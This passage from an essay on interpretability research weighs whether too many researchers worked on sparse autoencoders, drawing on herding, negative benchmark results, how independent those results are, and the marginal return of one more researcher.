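His account of the boom comes closer than most to describing herding. He attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. This is one person's impression, and he says he didn't follow the hype at its peak. He also says Google DeepMind's team stopped working on SAEs, which is a stronger claim than the team made in its own post. If the news usually became harsher as it spread, some people may have stopped working on SAEs for reasons the original authors would not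 have endorsed.

Some of the pessimism may be habitual in the field. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, writes that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing over minor setbacks than anyone else in AI, and he doesn't accept that their field is in worse shape than others. He says this in his notes on a song that makes fun of SAEs, so he is hardly defending the method.

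Neither side has measured what the alternatives would have produced. A field is over-invested in SAEs if some of its people would have achieved more elsewhere. The tests of 2025 don't show whether that is true, because they compared SAEs with probes and prompts on particular tasks rather than comparing a year spent on SAEs with a year spent on, say, circuits.

### Negative results as a product of the crowd

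We know a lot about the weaknesses of SAEs partly because so many people worked on them. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have to train SAEs for their main experiments, because Google DeepMind and another group had released full sets. AxBench took its list of concepts from the published descriptions of the same Google DeepMind SAEs. A less popular method has no publicly released models and no website for browsing features, and few people would read a paper about its failure.

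Suppose two methods are equally good and each fails 30% of comparisons. Researchers run 20 comparisons on the popular method and 2 on the obscure one (these numbers are also invented). The popular method will fail about six times, while the obscure one has a 49% chance of never failing. A reader who counts failures would prefer the obscure method for no good reason. The proportion of failures is a better measure, but two comparisons without a failure are almost no evidence that a method is reliable.

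The negative results are also less independent than they look. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the probing paper and Google DeepMind's post. Atticus Geiger co-wrote AxBench, MIB and the 2024 study of geographical facts. Several of the experiments use the same family of SAEs on the same family of models. This doesn't make the results wrong, and researchers who had invested in SAEs had little reason to want them to fail. But a flaw in those SAEs could affect several of the results at once, so the five results are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

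### What the last researcher to join added

Whether too many people worked on SAEs depends on the marginal return, or how much one more person adds, which even a fair average of all these results couldn't show. If SAEs had outperformed the alternatives in every comparison in 2025, the last student to join might still have contributed nothing, because the SAEs Google DeepMind had already released would have been good enough.

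There is some direct evidence on one kind of late work, new SAE designs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones made slightly better probes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so more than a year of new designs had produced no clear improvement on this measure. The newer designs do rebuild activations more accurately, and Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which made substantial progress on some known defects.

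Late work that tested the method may have been worth far more. The probing paper was a MATS project in Nanda's group, so the programme that brought many newcomers to SAEs also produced one of the best reasons to be cautious about them. If such a paper persuades 20 people to move a year earlier to topics where they are 10% more productive, it adds the equivalent of two years of one person's research, however badly SAEs performed in its experiments.

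Counting SAE papers gives that project the same weight as an eighth variant of the basic design. The coding rule's tag for criticism would separate them, and coders could add another tag for papers that compare SAEs with a strong rival method. If most of the late papers were variants and few were comparisons, the field's problem was more the choice of SAE projects than the number of people working on them.
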